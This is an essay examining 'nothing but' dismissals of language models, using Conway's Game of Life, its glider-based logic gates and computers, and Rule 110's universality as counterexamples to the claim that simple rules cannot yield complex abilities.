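# Cellular automata, ant colonies and the claim that AI is "nothing but" simple steps

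## What "nothing but" arguments claim and what a counterexample can refute

A "nothing but" argument takes a true low-level description of a system and concludes that the system cannot have some ability. For example, someone might argue that a computer will never play good chess because it only shuffles ones and zeros. Today the argument is usually made about large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on the grounds that they just predict the next word. People who reject the argument often point to systems whose parts follow very simple rules but which do much more as a whole. One is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Another is Rule 110, which needs only a single row of cells. A third is the ant colony, which Douglas Hofstadter used in 1979 as a picture of a mind with mindless parts. These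 examples refute a narrower claim than the people who use them sometimes suppose.

### The slogans and the systems

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, collects slogans such as "glorified autocomplete", "bullshit generators" and "high-tech parlor tricks". Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia wrote *Wet Bags of Atoms Teaching Sand to Think* (2026) in reply to such remarks on social media. His favourite is "teaching sand to think", which refers to silicon coming from sand. Some of these phrases began as part of a more careful argument. "Stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, and Lin points out that it was shorthand for a broad critique of the scale of the models, the origins of their data and the harms of synthetic text. The idea that models string words together without reference to meaning was only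 one part of that critique. People then took the phrase out of context and used it as a complete theory of what language models are.

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, put the number of weights at between 10^10 and 10^12. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words (GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics"), and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds in a stretch of real text such as "The cat is on the", compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. In symbols, it lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over a huge body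 of text. After billions of steps, the model predicts well. To produce a whole answer, a program repeatedly picks one token from the probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the model again, which is called autoregressive decoding.

Developers then train the model further. In the most familiar method, people rank the model's answers, a second model learns to imitate the rankings, and developers use its scores to adjust the first model's weights again. Next, they put the model inside a product where some of its output can trigger a web search or run code, and the result goes back into the next input. Lin notes that such a loop can work as a decision-making controller even though each call to the model is still next-token prediction.

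A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states. Its only operation is to update all the cells at once at every tick, using one fixed rule that gives each cell its new state from its own current state and the states of nearby cells. Once someone has picked the rule, the only choice left is the starting pattern, meaning the states of all the cells before the first tick. In the smallest interesting family, the cells form a single row and are either black or white, and a cell's next colour depends on itself and the cell on either side. Three cells can show eight combinations and a rule assigns a colour to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules, many of them dull. *Probing AI's limits*, an explainer from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences (LIMS), contrasts rule 0, which blanks the row whatever the starting pattern, with rule 30, which turns one black cell into a spreading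 mass of irregular triangles.

The standard test of whether a system that produces complicated patterns can also compute is to compare it with a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer. AXR Lab's *turtles all the way down* describes this machine as having an endless tape of 0s and 1s and a set of rules that determine, given the machine's current state, whether to leave or swap the symbol it meets. Turing showed that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape starts with a description of that other machine. A system is universal, or Turing-complete, if it can carry out any computation a computer can, given a suitable starting pattern or input and unlimited time and memory. The Game of Life is universal, and hobbyists and researchers have built working parts of computers inside it, including the logic gates in Carlini's *Improved Logic Gates on Conway's Game of Life*. Matthew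 Cook proved that Rule 110 is also universal. A language model is a computer program, so either automaton could run one with the right starting pattern, though extremely slowly.

### The argument in two premises

"LLMs are just predictive text", Mills (2026), in *LLMs are just predictive text!*, complains, "isn't an argument; it's a claim". That is right, and it is easy to supply what is missing:

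1. The system only does X.
2. Nothing that only does X can do Y.
3. Therefore the system cannot do Y.

If both premises are true, so is the conclusion. But people who use the slogans state only premise 1, which is usually the better supported of the two, and leave out premise 2. Three replies from early 2026 challenge different parts of the argument, so it helps to distinguish them.

The journalist Kelsey Piper attacks premise 1 in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. Piper was answering a June 2025 Atlantic article in which Tyler Austin Harper wrote that language models produce text by making statistical guesses about which word is likely to follow another. Piper installed GPT-2, a small, old model trained only on next-token prediction, and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the sentence with invented political history. When Piper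 added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 continued that too, as if it were more prose. Claude, which has had further training, wrote a poem about Rutherford B. Hayes. One commenter objected that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage, and that the later training merely shifts the predictions.

The commenter is right that every answer from these models comes out as a series of next-token probabilities. Premise 1 is true in that thin sense, but it then describes only the form of the output, and a person at a keyboard also produces one character at a time. Harper's version has more content, since a system that could only guess what would usually come next in ordinary text would be limited, but that version is false of the models people use. Anyone who defends premise 1 in the thin sense therefore needs premise 2 to be that nothing that gives its answers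 one token at a time can do Y, which hardly anyone would accept if they saw it written down.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander addresses the commenters' side of this dispute. He accepts that AI predicts tokens but argues that the commenters confuse levels. Training rewarded next-token prediction, but it does not follow that the finished system works by thinking about what the next token will be. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, yet a person doing algebra is thinking about algebra. Alexander adds a closer parallel from neuroscience, the theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensations. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, also make the comparison with evolution, joking that humans are "just next-child producers", and are more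 open about its limits. Our ancestors' world was perhaps richer than a collection of online text, and competition for resources may have pushed evolution towards thought in ways that text prediction does not. A critic could build an argument on those differences, but it would concern environments and pressures rather than the simplicity of the training goal.

Turner argues against premise 2 by telling readers that they are wet bags of atoms and that every thought they have had is particles obeying physics. If obeying only simple low-level laws ruled out thinking, people couldn't think either. Turner then appeals to emergence, the idea that higher-level descriptions pick out real patterns, but that is a separate and harder question, and the reductio doesn't depend on it. Anyone who grants that people think and that they consist of atoms has to give up the general form of premise 2.

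Millière and Buckner call the mistake the Redescription Fallacy. A critic commits it by arguing that a system cannot have or model some cognitive capacity simply because its operations can also be described in more deflationary terms, such as statistics or linear algebra. In their example, it would be silly to say that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. Such an argument is valid, they write, if it comes with evidence that a system so described is inherently incapable of the thing in question, which means that premise 2 needs a defence. Many arrangements of hammers and strings produce only noise, and Millière and Buckner think what matters is whether the operations, "when appropriately organized", can carry out the right process.

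### What a cellular automaton can refute

Cellular automata bear only on premise 2. They cannot show whether a language model only predicts tokens, but they can supply an existence proof, one actual case that refutes a claim that no case is possible. The case must really do Y, and it must do Y by doing only X. If Y is arithmetic, Rule 30's triangles fail the first condition, because they look impressive but are no evidence of calculation. A case fails the second condition if someone outside the grid does the hard part while translating the problem into a starting pattern or reading off the answer.

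In Turner's example of people and atoms, Y is beyond dispute because people do think, but nobody can write down the complete low-level story and check that it leaves nothing out. Someone who believes that minds involve more than physics will simply deny that people are only atoms. A cellular automaton's rule is short, and anyone can confirm that nothing else is going on. The only difficulty is showing that the automaton does Y, and for computation there are proofs. Because the Game of Life is universal, for any task that an ordinary computer program can perform, some starting pattern makes the Game of Life perform it. If Y is conscious experience, a proof of universality doesn't settle the question unless one already believes that the right computation is enough for experience.

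Premise 2 has misled experts about automata themselves. In *Claims of non-universality*, Wolfram reports that people put forward several erroneous proofs that particular kinds of simple cellular automata could not be universal. The mistake was usually a hidden assumption that computation has to happen in some specific way, which is not how Rule 110 computes. Wolfram draws no conclusion there about minds or language models, and none would follow.

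Other work that brings automata or universality into the discussion of language models is similarly modest, at least when its exact inferences are read closely. Roger Dearnaley's essay *A Chinese Room Containing a Stack of Stochastic Parrots* grants that a single layer of a language model might fairly count as "just a stochastic parrot", but questions the assumption that anything made only of parrots must itself behave like a parrot. Dearnaley cites neurons, Turing completeness and a theorem that neural networks with enough units can approximate any continuous function, and concludes that the assumption looks unjustified. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), a paper about populations of small language models, contrasts them with the Game of Life. A single Life cell can do nothing by itself, so any ability of a Life pattern must come from the arrangement. Because a language model is already competent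 alone, the paper argues that anyone who thinks a group of them has some new collective ability has to demonstrate it.

How much of the argument remains after a successful counterexample depends on how strong premise 2 was, which critics rarely specify. The premise could mean any of the following.

- **The broad premise:** no system that follows simple rules can do Y.
- **The architecture premise:** no system built to this design can do Y, for instance no neural network of the type that language models use.
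- **The model premise:** this particular trained model cannot do Y.

Let R be the set of all simple-rule systems, A the subset of R with the architecture in question, and m one trained model in A. The broad premise is that no system in R does Y, the architecture premise is that no system in A does Y, and the model premise is that m does not do Y. The Game of Life is in R but not in A, so if it does Y, that refutes the broad premise but not the other two. If m does Y, all three premises are false.

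In Piper's small experiment, GPT-2 could not write a poem on request, but Claude, which is also a transformer, could. So for Y = "write a poem on request", the architecture premise is false, and the model premise is true of GPT-2 but false of Claude. No theorem about cellular automata would have shown which of the two models could write the poem.

The architecture premise can also be true. Dearnaley mentions that a language model has a fixed number of layers, typically some tens, so it cannot run a long loop while computing a single token, and some calculations need long loops. The Game of Life doesn't refute this, because it can run for as many steps as a calculation requires. The relevant reply is that autoregressive decoding lets language models write down intermediate steps and read them back, which gives them a loop. People have to study the architecture to find out whether that loop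 is enough.

Many people seem to hold the model premise only because they hold the broad one, so refuting the broad premise matters. They find it obvious that multiplying matrices could never add up to planning or understanding, and have no test result in mind. Rule 110 removes that reason, so they need another one, though they may still be right about the model.

### When "just" names a missing ingredient

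Some dismissals of AI don't depend on the simplicity of its steps. Hussain and colleagues criticise "Justaism", a term from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, because people who say "just a next-token predictor" often don't say which capacity the models lack. They explicitly exempt critics who do. John Searle argued that manipulating symbols by their shape is not understanding them, and Bender and Alexander Koller argued that form is different from meaning. *In defense of stochastic parrots* makes a similar point with the parrot, which can learn to mimic speech but does not grasp what the words mean as a person does.

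When these critics say "it only does X", they mean that the model lacks some ingredient that Y requires, and so cannot do Y. This is a much better argument, and the Game of Life is nearly irrelevant to it. To count against it, an automaton would have to do Y without that ingredient. Life computes without senses or any contact with what words refer to, but these critics never said that computing requires those things.

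*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) is a recent scholarly example, which concerns abduction, the kind of inference that finds an explanation for a puzzling fact. According to the paper, a model completes a sentence about cause and effect because it has learned the causal relation as an association between words, and so-called reasoning models are still doing token completion. The paper also concedes that the models' explanations are increasingly hard to tell from human ones. If abduction means producing good explanations, this concession undermines most of the argument. If it means a certain process behind the explanations, "token completion" doesn't settle whether a model has that process, because the phrase only describes how the model produces its output. Finding out whether training built something in the weights that does the job of abduction would require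 examining the model's internals.

Some critics do test the models. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes what it calls the Robustness Strategy. If a model has a capacity, it should succeed at all the tasks for which that capacity is enough. It fails at some of them, so we should be less confident that it has the capacity. This argument relies on the behaviour of a particular model and needs no claim about what simple rules can do. It can be challenged in ordinary ways, such as by showing that a failure has another cause. Models famously miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", which the paper attributes to tokenisation. The model receives the word as a few chunks rather than as individual letters, so the failure is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

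The Game of Life also appears in a sceptical essay, Rohit Krishnan's *What can LLMs never do?* (2024), which examines why the models of that time could not play it and traces such failures to the way the models are built. Krishnan had noticed that models kept passing tests that people had set as impossible for them, yet still failed at things that looked easy. This observation doesn't conflict with the proof that Life is universal, because a grid of cells can carry out any computation even if a particular model loses track of the grid.

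Millière and Buckner illustrate the missing-ingredient view with a thought experiment from the philosopher Ned Block. Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that stores a reply to every possible remark and looks up the right one. It would converse as well as a person, but few philosophers would call it intelligent. "It just looks up the answer" is a fair objection to Blockhead because the machine does work that way, and because looking up stored replies is the wrong kind of process for intelligence. Millière and Buckner propose treating "language models are Blockheads" as a null hypothesis and testing it against evidence. They think the evidence goes against it, though they accept that models sometimes reproduce their training text.

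### From "it is only X" to "there is nothing to worry about"

Much of the heat in this debate comes from the conclusions people draw from "nothing but" claims. *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk Aaronson gave in February 2024, lists the familiar lines (GPT is "justa" next-token predictor, "justa" function approximator, "justa" stochastic parrot) and then the supposed conclusion that AI taking over from humanity is science fiction, or a cynical distraction from nearer harms. Piper's article in The Argument makes a similar observation about the press. If the claim about word-guessing were true, it would be grounds for dismissing both the industry's promises and the warnings that AI systems might act against human interests, and Piper thinks this is a good part of its appeal.

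Suppose a critic has shown that language models do not understand anything. To conclude that they are safe, the critic must add the premise that a system without understanding cannot do what the warnings describe, such as carry out a long plan, mislead the people supervising it, or break into a computer. Whether a system does these things does not depend on what we call the process. When a visitor to Aaronson's blog insisted that GPT only seems to interpret sentences and learn, Aaronson replied that it will then only seem to change civilization. He keeps two questions separate for this reason. Whether AI will outperform people or threaten them is an empirical question, whether it "truly" thinks is a philosophical one, and a person could consistently answer yes to either and no to the other.

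People also make the opposite inference. One of Piper's readers, who was also irritated by talk of parrots, had recently seen several commentators write as though disproving the parrot thesis meant superintelligence was five or ten years away.

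## Conway's Game of Life: from counting neighbours to a working computer

The British mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970, and Martin Gardner made it famous that October in a column in *Scientific American*. The grid is unlimited, each square cell is either live or dead, and each has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. The rule for each step is:

- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.
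- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

Turney (2024), in *Evolution of Spots and Stripes in Cellular Automata*, quotes Conway's aims from Gardner's column. Conway wanted it to be hard to prove that any given starting pattern grows for ever, though some should appear to. He also wanted some simple patterns to change for a long time before they die out, freeze or start repeating. He was looking for a rule whose results are hard to foresee, and a working computer was not among the quoted aims.

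If three live cells sit in a row with nothing else nearby, the middle one has two live neighbours and survives, but each end cell has only one and dies. The dead cells directly above and below the middle each touch all three live cells, so they become live. The cells above and below the ends touch only two live cells and stay dead. The row has become a column, and the same counting turns it back into a row at the next step. Life enthusiasts call this pattern a blinker.

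The glider has five live cells. Here are its first four steps, with # for a live cell:

```
start     step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

At the first step, the top cell and the left-hand cell of the row of three each have only one live neighbour and die. The other three live cells have two or three live neighbours each and survive. Two dead cells touch exactly three live ones and become live, one at the left of the second row and one under the middle of the row of three. The dead cell in the centre touches all five live cells, which is too many for a birth. After three more steps, the original shape reappears one cell lower and one cell further right. The cells themselves stay in place, but the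 shape keeps travelling diagonally until it hits other live cells, so it can be used as a signal.

### Gliders as wires and switches

A computer needs a steady supply of signals, and at first nobody knew whether Life could provide one. A pattern that sent out gliders forever would have to grow without limit, and there was a $50 prize for settling whether any pattern could. Bill Gosper won it in November 1970 with the glider gun. Brown, Karpovich and colleagues (2023) explain how it works in *Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic*. Its main component is the queen bee, a small pattern that reappears facing the other way after 15 steps and leaves a clump of live cells behind. A lone queen bee soon runs into this debris and falls apart. Gosper arranged two queen bees so that both keep going, and their interaction releases one glider every 30 steps.

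A stream from a gun has a slot for a glider every 30 steps. A glider stands for 1 and an empty slot stands for 0. Two gliders destroy each other if they meet at right angles with the correct timing. Rendell (2014), in *Turing Machine Universality of the Game of Life*, lists the logic gates that Conway made from such collisions.

A NOT gate uses a gun to send an unbroken stream of gliders across the path of an input stream, A. Each glider in A meets one from the gun, and the two destroy each other. The gun's other gliders pass through the gaps in A, so beyond the crossing the gun's stream has a glider exactly where A had none.

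For an AND gate, the gun's stream then crosses a second input, B. If A was 1, the gun's glider has already been destroyed, so any glider in B passes unharmed. If A was 0, the gun's glider is still there and destroys any glider in B. The output is what remains of B's stream. An OR gate uses the same two crossings but takes what remains of the gun's stream. That stream has a glider only if A and B were both 0, so a NOT gate turns it into "A or B".

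| A | B | Gun's stream after crossing A (NOT A) | B's stream after the crossing (A AND B) | Gun's stream after both crossings (neither A nor B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

NOT, AND and OR are enough to write any formula of logic. *Minimal Glider-Gun in a 2D Cellular Automaton* (2017) credits this theorem to Emil Post and applies it to a different automaton. Real circuits also have to deal with leftover gliders, which would fly on and hit other parts. Designers block them with eaters, small stationary patterns that absorb a glider and then recover their shape. *Implementation of Logical Functions in the Game of Life* uses one kind of eater to stop streams and another to detect whether a glider has arrived. The glider streams that act as wires also have to cross, and two full streams would collide. Conway thinned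 them to one glider every 60 steps, which leaves room for the other stream to pass.

In the mid-1980s David Buckingham and Mark Niemiec built an adder from such parts. Two streams of gliders go in, each encoding a binary number with the lowest digit first, and one stream comes out. In Rendell's example the inputs are 0111 and 1100, which represent 14 and 3, and after 900 steps the adder has produced 10001, or 17.

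Wolfram's early 2025 history of Life engineering, *What Can We Learn about Engineering and Innovation from Half a Century*, shows a pattern that finds prime numbers. It releases a small moving pattern at step 100 + 120n only if n is prime, so one emerges at step 940 (n = 7) but none at step 1,060 (n = 8). Inside, streams of gliders represent the multiples of every number and destroy whatever would otherwise have emerged when n is not prime.

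### Memory, and the argument of 1982

A computer built only from gates has a fixed amount of storage. A universal machine needs unlimited storage, and Conway used the empty part of the grid to provide it. A block is a two-by-two square of live cells that never changes if nothing touches it. Conway showed that one volley of gliders can push a block along a diagonal and another can pull it back, so the block's distance from its home position can store a number of any size. A circuit can also detect whether the block is in its home position, which represents zero.

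This is all a counter machine requires. The machine has a few counters and a program built from two working instructions. One adds 1 to a counter. The other subtracts 1 or, if the counter is already at zero, jumps to a different place in the program. To add two counters, for example, the program keeps subtracting 1 from the first and adding 1 to the second until the first reaches zero.

Marvin Minsky had shown in 1967 that even a machine this limited can match a Turing machine with its endless tape. Suppose the tape holds only 0s and 1s. The counter machine treats everything to the right of the Turing machine's head as one binary number, with the lowest digit nearest the head, and everything to the left as another. If the symbols to the right are 1, 0, 1 and then blanks, the right-hand number is 1 + 4 = 5. To move the head one place to the right, the counter machine halves 5 and gets 2 with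 remainder 1. The remainder is the symbol now under the head, and 2 represents the tape beyond it. The counter machine also doubles the left-hand number and adds the symbol it has just written. Doubling is easy with counters, since the program only has to take 1 from one counter and add 2 to another until the first is empty.

Elwyn Berlekamp, Conway and Richard Guy published their argument that the Game of Life is universal in their 1982 book *Winning Ways*. Guns and collisions provide the logic, and sliding blocks provide the counters, which can imitate any Turing machine. They argued that a pattern able to do this must exist, but nobody had assembled one. Their method for moving a block by three cells took 30 gliders.

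### The machines people built

In 1990 Dean Hickerson built a sliding-block memory that needed only two gliders to pull the block one cell closer and three to push it away. In 2002 Paul Chapman built a universal counter machine with twelve counters of this kind and 87 instructions. According to Rendell, the machine starts with 240,000 live cells in an area of 3,800 by 18,860 cells and takes about 32.5 million steps to add 1 and 1.

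Chapman's machine does the sum, but a sceptic could complain that the user has to encode the problem and decode the answer, which is harder than adding 1 and 1. The machine packs each list of numbers into a single number by using them as powers of primes. To set two counters to 1 each, the user has to enter 2¹ × 3¹ = 6, and at the end has to factorise a number to read the result. This doesn't affect the proof, because the same encoding works for every program and contains no answers, but it makes the proof harder to appreciate. Rendell gives the difficulty of the encoding as a reason for building a Turing machine instead.

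Rendell's first machine, finished in 2000, has three internal states and three symbols, and its program doubles the length of a string of 1s. The program is stored in a three-by-three array of memory cells, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each memory cell is a loop that gliders travel around once every 240 steps. The loop has eight slots, each of which either contains a glider or is empty. These eight bits specify the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. To look up an entry, the machine sends one signal along a row and another along a column, and their collision opens the memory cell where they meet.

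The tape consists of two stacks, one on either side of the head. Each compartment of a stack traps up to three gliders, which bounce back and forth between two glider streams. The combination of gliders and gaps represents a symbol. The head stays where it is, and to move the tape, one stack passes a symbol to the head and the other takes one from it.

Martínez, Seck-Tuoh-Mora and Zenil (2013) write in *Computation and Universality* that this machine completed the universality of Life. That seems too generous, since the 2000 machine had one fixed program and a short tape. Rendell's universal version came in 2010. It has 13 states, 8 symbols and stacks 72 compartments long. It covers 12,690 by 12,652 cells, and each of its cycles takes 18,960 Life steps.

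Rendell had the universal machine imitate other Turing machines, including one that multiplies numbers written as strings of 1s. That machine takes 443 cycles to multiply four by four. The universal machine needs 57,108 cycles to imitate them, and the grid needs about 1.08 billion steps to run the universal machine. Those steps took 21 minutes on a laptop. The user then counts the 1s to get the answer. In every step, each cell is updated using only its current state and its number of live neighbours.

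Even this machine had a limited tape. In *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life*, Rendell describes a solution in which two convoys of moving patterns fly outwards and send back gliders. The gliders collide to build new blank compartments faster than the machine can fill them. *Universal computer*, an article in the enthusiasts' encyclopedia LifeWiki, dates this version to 2011 and explains that a fully universal version of Rendell's machine would previously have required an infinitely large starting pattern, with all the tape already in place.

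### Patterns that build, copy and repeat

Rendell's convoys work because well-aimed gliders can make almost anything that Life engineers use. Three gliders can collide to make an oscillator, and eight can make a glider gun. John von Neumann, who worked on cellular automata in the 1940s, asked whether a machine could build a copy of itself, and Life engineers took up the question. Adam Goucher's computer-constructor of 2009 combines a universal computer with a construction arm that emits gliders. Goucher made it entirely from five kinds of small stationary object so that the arm could in principle build the whole machine. The machine has 482,000 live cells in an area 84,600 cells by 73,400.

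Andrew Wade's Gemini, from May 2010, was the first pattern to copy itself. Gliders moving back and forth between its two ends carry the building instructions. In about 34 million steps, Gemini builds a new copy of itself and destroys the old one. In 2013 Dave Greene completed a pattern that copies everything, including the instructions.

These machines are enormous partly because people built them from parts they understood. Wolfram follows the development of one spaceship, or travelling pattern, that advances 31 cells every 240 steps by laying blocks in front of itself and clearing away the building equipment behind. The first version, from 2014, measured 934,852 by 290,482 cells, while one from early 2025 measures 11,974 by 45,755. Other recent finds are tiny. One uses the R-pentomino, a starting pattern of five cells that produces 1,103 steps of disorder before it settles. On 8 February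 2025 an enthusiast found a way to confine it with other objects so that it repeats every 80 steps, and by the end of the day it was part of the most compact spaceship gun so far.

Some simple questions about the rule remained open long after the first computer. Life enthusiasts had long wondered whether an oscillator, a pattern that returns to its starting state after a fixed number of steps (its period), could have any period. In 1996 Buckingham showed how to make oscillators of every period from 61 upwards by sending a signal round a closed track, because the signal takes longer to return on a longer track. Mike Playle's Snark, a stationary pattern that turns gliders through a right angle, later lowered the minimum to 43.

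Below 43, people had to find an oscillator for each period separately. Sometimes they could combine two oscillators. For example, one of period 4 and one of period 5 can be placed close enough to switch on a cell between them whenever both are at the right point, and that cell then has period 20. Without this interaction, the pair wouldn't count as a period-20 oscillator, because no individual cell would have that period. Combining oscillators doesn't help with primes such as 19 and 41, which were the last two periods to be found, in 2023. Brown and colleagues prove that all periods exist by using the track method for 43 and above and giving a table with an example of every smaller period. Readers can check the examples by running them.

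### Why no method foresees every pattern's fate

The rule fits in two sentences, and a computer applies it without error. Yet no procedure can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out completely, because patterns in Life can work as computers.

Alan Turing's work of 1936 led to the result that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program, H, existed, someone could use it to write another program, D. D would take the text of any program, use H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and then do the opposite, running for ever if H outputs "it stops" and stopping if H outputs "it runs for ever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H outputs about it, so H is wrong in either case. Therefore no H can always be right.

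Rendell's construction gives a mechanical way to turn any program and input into a starting pattern in Life that runs the program on that input. *Winning Ways* added the idea that a Life computer could finish by sending gliders to destroy itself, leaving an empty grid. A pattern built this way dies out if and only if its program stops. A method that could always predict whether patterns die out could therefore always predict whether programs stop, which is impossible. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) states that no general algorithm can predict whether a starting pattern will die out or keep some live cells indefinitely. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable.

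*Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics* (2017) sketches a proof carried out within the Life grid itself. The proof uses "Life in Life", a pattern in which huge blocks of cells each imitate a single Life cell. It reaches a contradiction by swapping the meanings of two oscillators that represent the two possible answers.

In physics, people can always blame a failed prediction on a law they haven't found yet. *More Really is Different* (2008) uses systems like Life to rule out that explanation, because we know their complete rules, the equivalent of a theory of everything. Those rules still give us no general way to answer questions about the long run. We can run a pattern and watch, but if it hasn't died out after a billion steps, it may still do so at the next one.

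The theorem rules out a single method that works for every pattern, but some patterns, such as the blinker, are easy to predict. The theorem also depends on the grid being unlimited. Turney's experiments use a grid of 60 by 60 cells with its edges joined, which has 2^3600 possible arrangements. Any pattern on that grid must eventually return to an earlier arrangement and then repeat the same cycle forever, so running it long enough shows everything it will ever do. But this could take up to 2^3600 steps, a number with more than a thousand digits, and no computer will ever run for that many.

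Salo and Törmä (2022) remark in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?* that decades of study had produced almost no theorems about Life's long-run behaviour. They made progress by working backwards from patterns to their possible pasts. Most patterns have many, but with a constraint-solving program they found a patch of cells that can appear only if it was already there one step earlier. No collision of gliders can build it, so some stationary patterns are impossible to construct in Life even though it can run any computation.

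In *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared*, Gan, Li and Zhu (2026) answered a question that Salo and Törmä had left open. Their theorem concerns a pattern and a copy of it rotated by 90 degrees. Either can be on the grid after any number of steps, given the right starting pattern. But for any given placement of the two, there is a number of steps after which they can't both be there.

The proof also works backwards in time. If the first pattern is present at a late step, it must have been in the same place two steps earlier, four steps earlier, and so on. A vertical strip of repeating cells must also have extended from it, and this strip must have been longer at earlier steps. The turned pattern requires a horizontal strip that lengthens in the same way. Far enough back, the two strips cross, and some cell at the crossing would have to be both live and dead. Gan and colleagues checked two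 local steps of the proof by computer and proved the rest by hand.

### What the proof takes for granted

Universality assumes unlimited space and time, which ordinary computers lack just as any real Life grid does.

A condition more particular to Life is that the rest of the grid must be empty, or at least not interfere, because a stray glider can ruin a circuit. As far as Salo and Törmä know, this applies to every existing way to run an unlimited computation in Life. They used their self-preserving patches to design finite regions with a safeguard: if the region ends in a specified state, its computation must have gone right, whatever an adversary put in the rest of the grid. From this they proved that telling whether one finite pattern can ever turn into another in the same place is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. They did not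 extend the protection to computations of unlimited length.

The starting pattern is the condition that matters most for arguments about AI. Turney tried to evolve useful starting patterns instead of designing them. A program began with 1,000 random patches of 30 by 30 cells, ran each for 100 steps and scored the result by how closely it matched a target picture. It copied the better patches with random changes and dropped the worse ones. After a million new patches, the patterns that followed Conway's rule still matched the first target poorly, although a related rule called Coral gave a reasonable likeness. Turney attributes the difficulty to how a small change to a Life pattern can completely alter what grows from it. Matching a picture after 100 steps is a narrow test, so the result is little evidence about whether a better search could find a circuit.

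Search has contributed a great deal to Life engineering. People found the glider by chance while watching other patterns, and Wolfram finds that in recent years computer search has overtaken deliberate construction as the main source of new objects. But the searchers knew what they wanted, and people built the big computers by fitting known parts together. Even with the glider gun available from 1970, the universality argument took twelve years and Chapman's machine another twenty.

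Rendell's multiplier shows that a system which only counts neighbours can multiply. Rendell did not work out the products in advance, and the same machine will multiply other numbers if someone changes the 1s on its tape. Conway's rule made the multiplier possible, but Rendell still had to design it. A defender of a "nothing but" argument might therefore say that the intelligence in it belongs to Rendell, which is fair as a remark about where the design came from.

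## Rule 110: universal computation in a single row of cells

Conway chose Life's rule with some care, but nobody designed Rule 110. It is one of the 256 rules for a single row of black and white cells, and its number comes from its table. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the table is:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
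| New state of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The new states form the binary number 01101110, which is 64 + 32 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 110. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) gives a shorter version of the rule. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. All other cells stay the same.

A single 1 in a row of 0s develops like this, with each new row below the last:

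```
     1
    11
   111
  1101
 11111
110001
```

The 0 just to the left of the pattern always has a 1 on its right, so the pattern grows by one cell to the left at every step, and it never grows to the right. The middle 1 in the third row has a 1 on each side, so it turns into a 0. One step later it turns back into a 1, because the cell to its right is a 1. The fifth row is five 1s, and the inner three all turn into 0s at the next step.

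People already knew that a row of cells could compute if someone built the computer into the rule. Wolfram Science's *History* mentions an 18-colour rule that Alvy Ray Smith set up in 1970 to imitate a known universal Turing machine, and a seven-colour one from 1989. Rule 110 has two colours and eight table entries, far too few to contain a Turing machine, so any computing has to come from patterns that the rule happens to produce. Stephen Wolfram suspected by 1985 that it was universal, and in 1991 he asked Matthew Cook, then a young assistant, to work out a proof. Within a few months Cook was increasingly convinced that nobody would ever find one, but Wolfram insisted that he keep trying. In 1994 Cook found the main elements using a computer-aided design system he had developed for patterns in Rule 110. He published the proof ten years later in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*.

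### Cyclic tag systems

People who build machines in the Game of Life can send one stream of gliders around another, but in a single row, a signal has to go through whatever lies between its start and its destination. Cook therefore invented the cyclic tag system, a universal machine that needs almost no wiring.

A cyclic tag system has a tape of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of strings, its productions, which take turns. Each step deletes the first symbol on the tape. If that symbol was a 1, the system adds the current production to the end of the tape. If it was a 0, the system adds nothing. In both cases the turn passes to the next production, and after the last one it goes back to the first. Carney (2019), in *Computability and Tiling Problems*, gives an example with the productions 101, 110 and 10 and the starting tape 11:

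| Step | Current production | Tape before | Tape after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 11 | 1101 |
| 2 | 110 | 1101 | 101110 |
| 3 | 10 | 101110 | 0111010 |
| 4 | 101 | 0111010 | 111010 |
| 5 | 110 | 111010 | 11010110 |

At step 4 the first symbol is a 0, so the system skips the production 101 and the tape gets shorter. The system has no memory apart from the tape and its place in the list, and it can't reread a symbol. It doesn't look able to run arbitrary programs, though similar rewriting systems also appear in proofs about language models.

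### From a Turing machine to gliders

Cook proved that Rule 110 can compute anything a Turing machine can by combining three simulations. Tag systems, which predate cyclic tag systems, can simulate any Turing machine. Cyclic tag systems can simulate any tag system, and Rule 110 can simulate any cyclic tag system.

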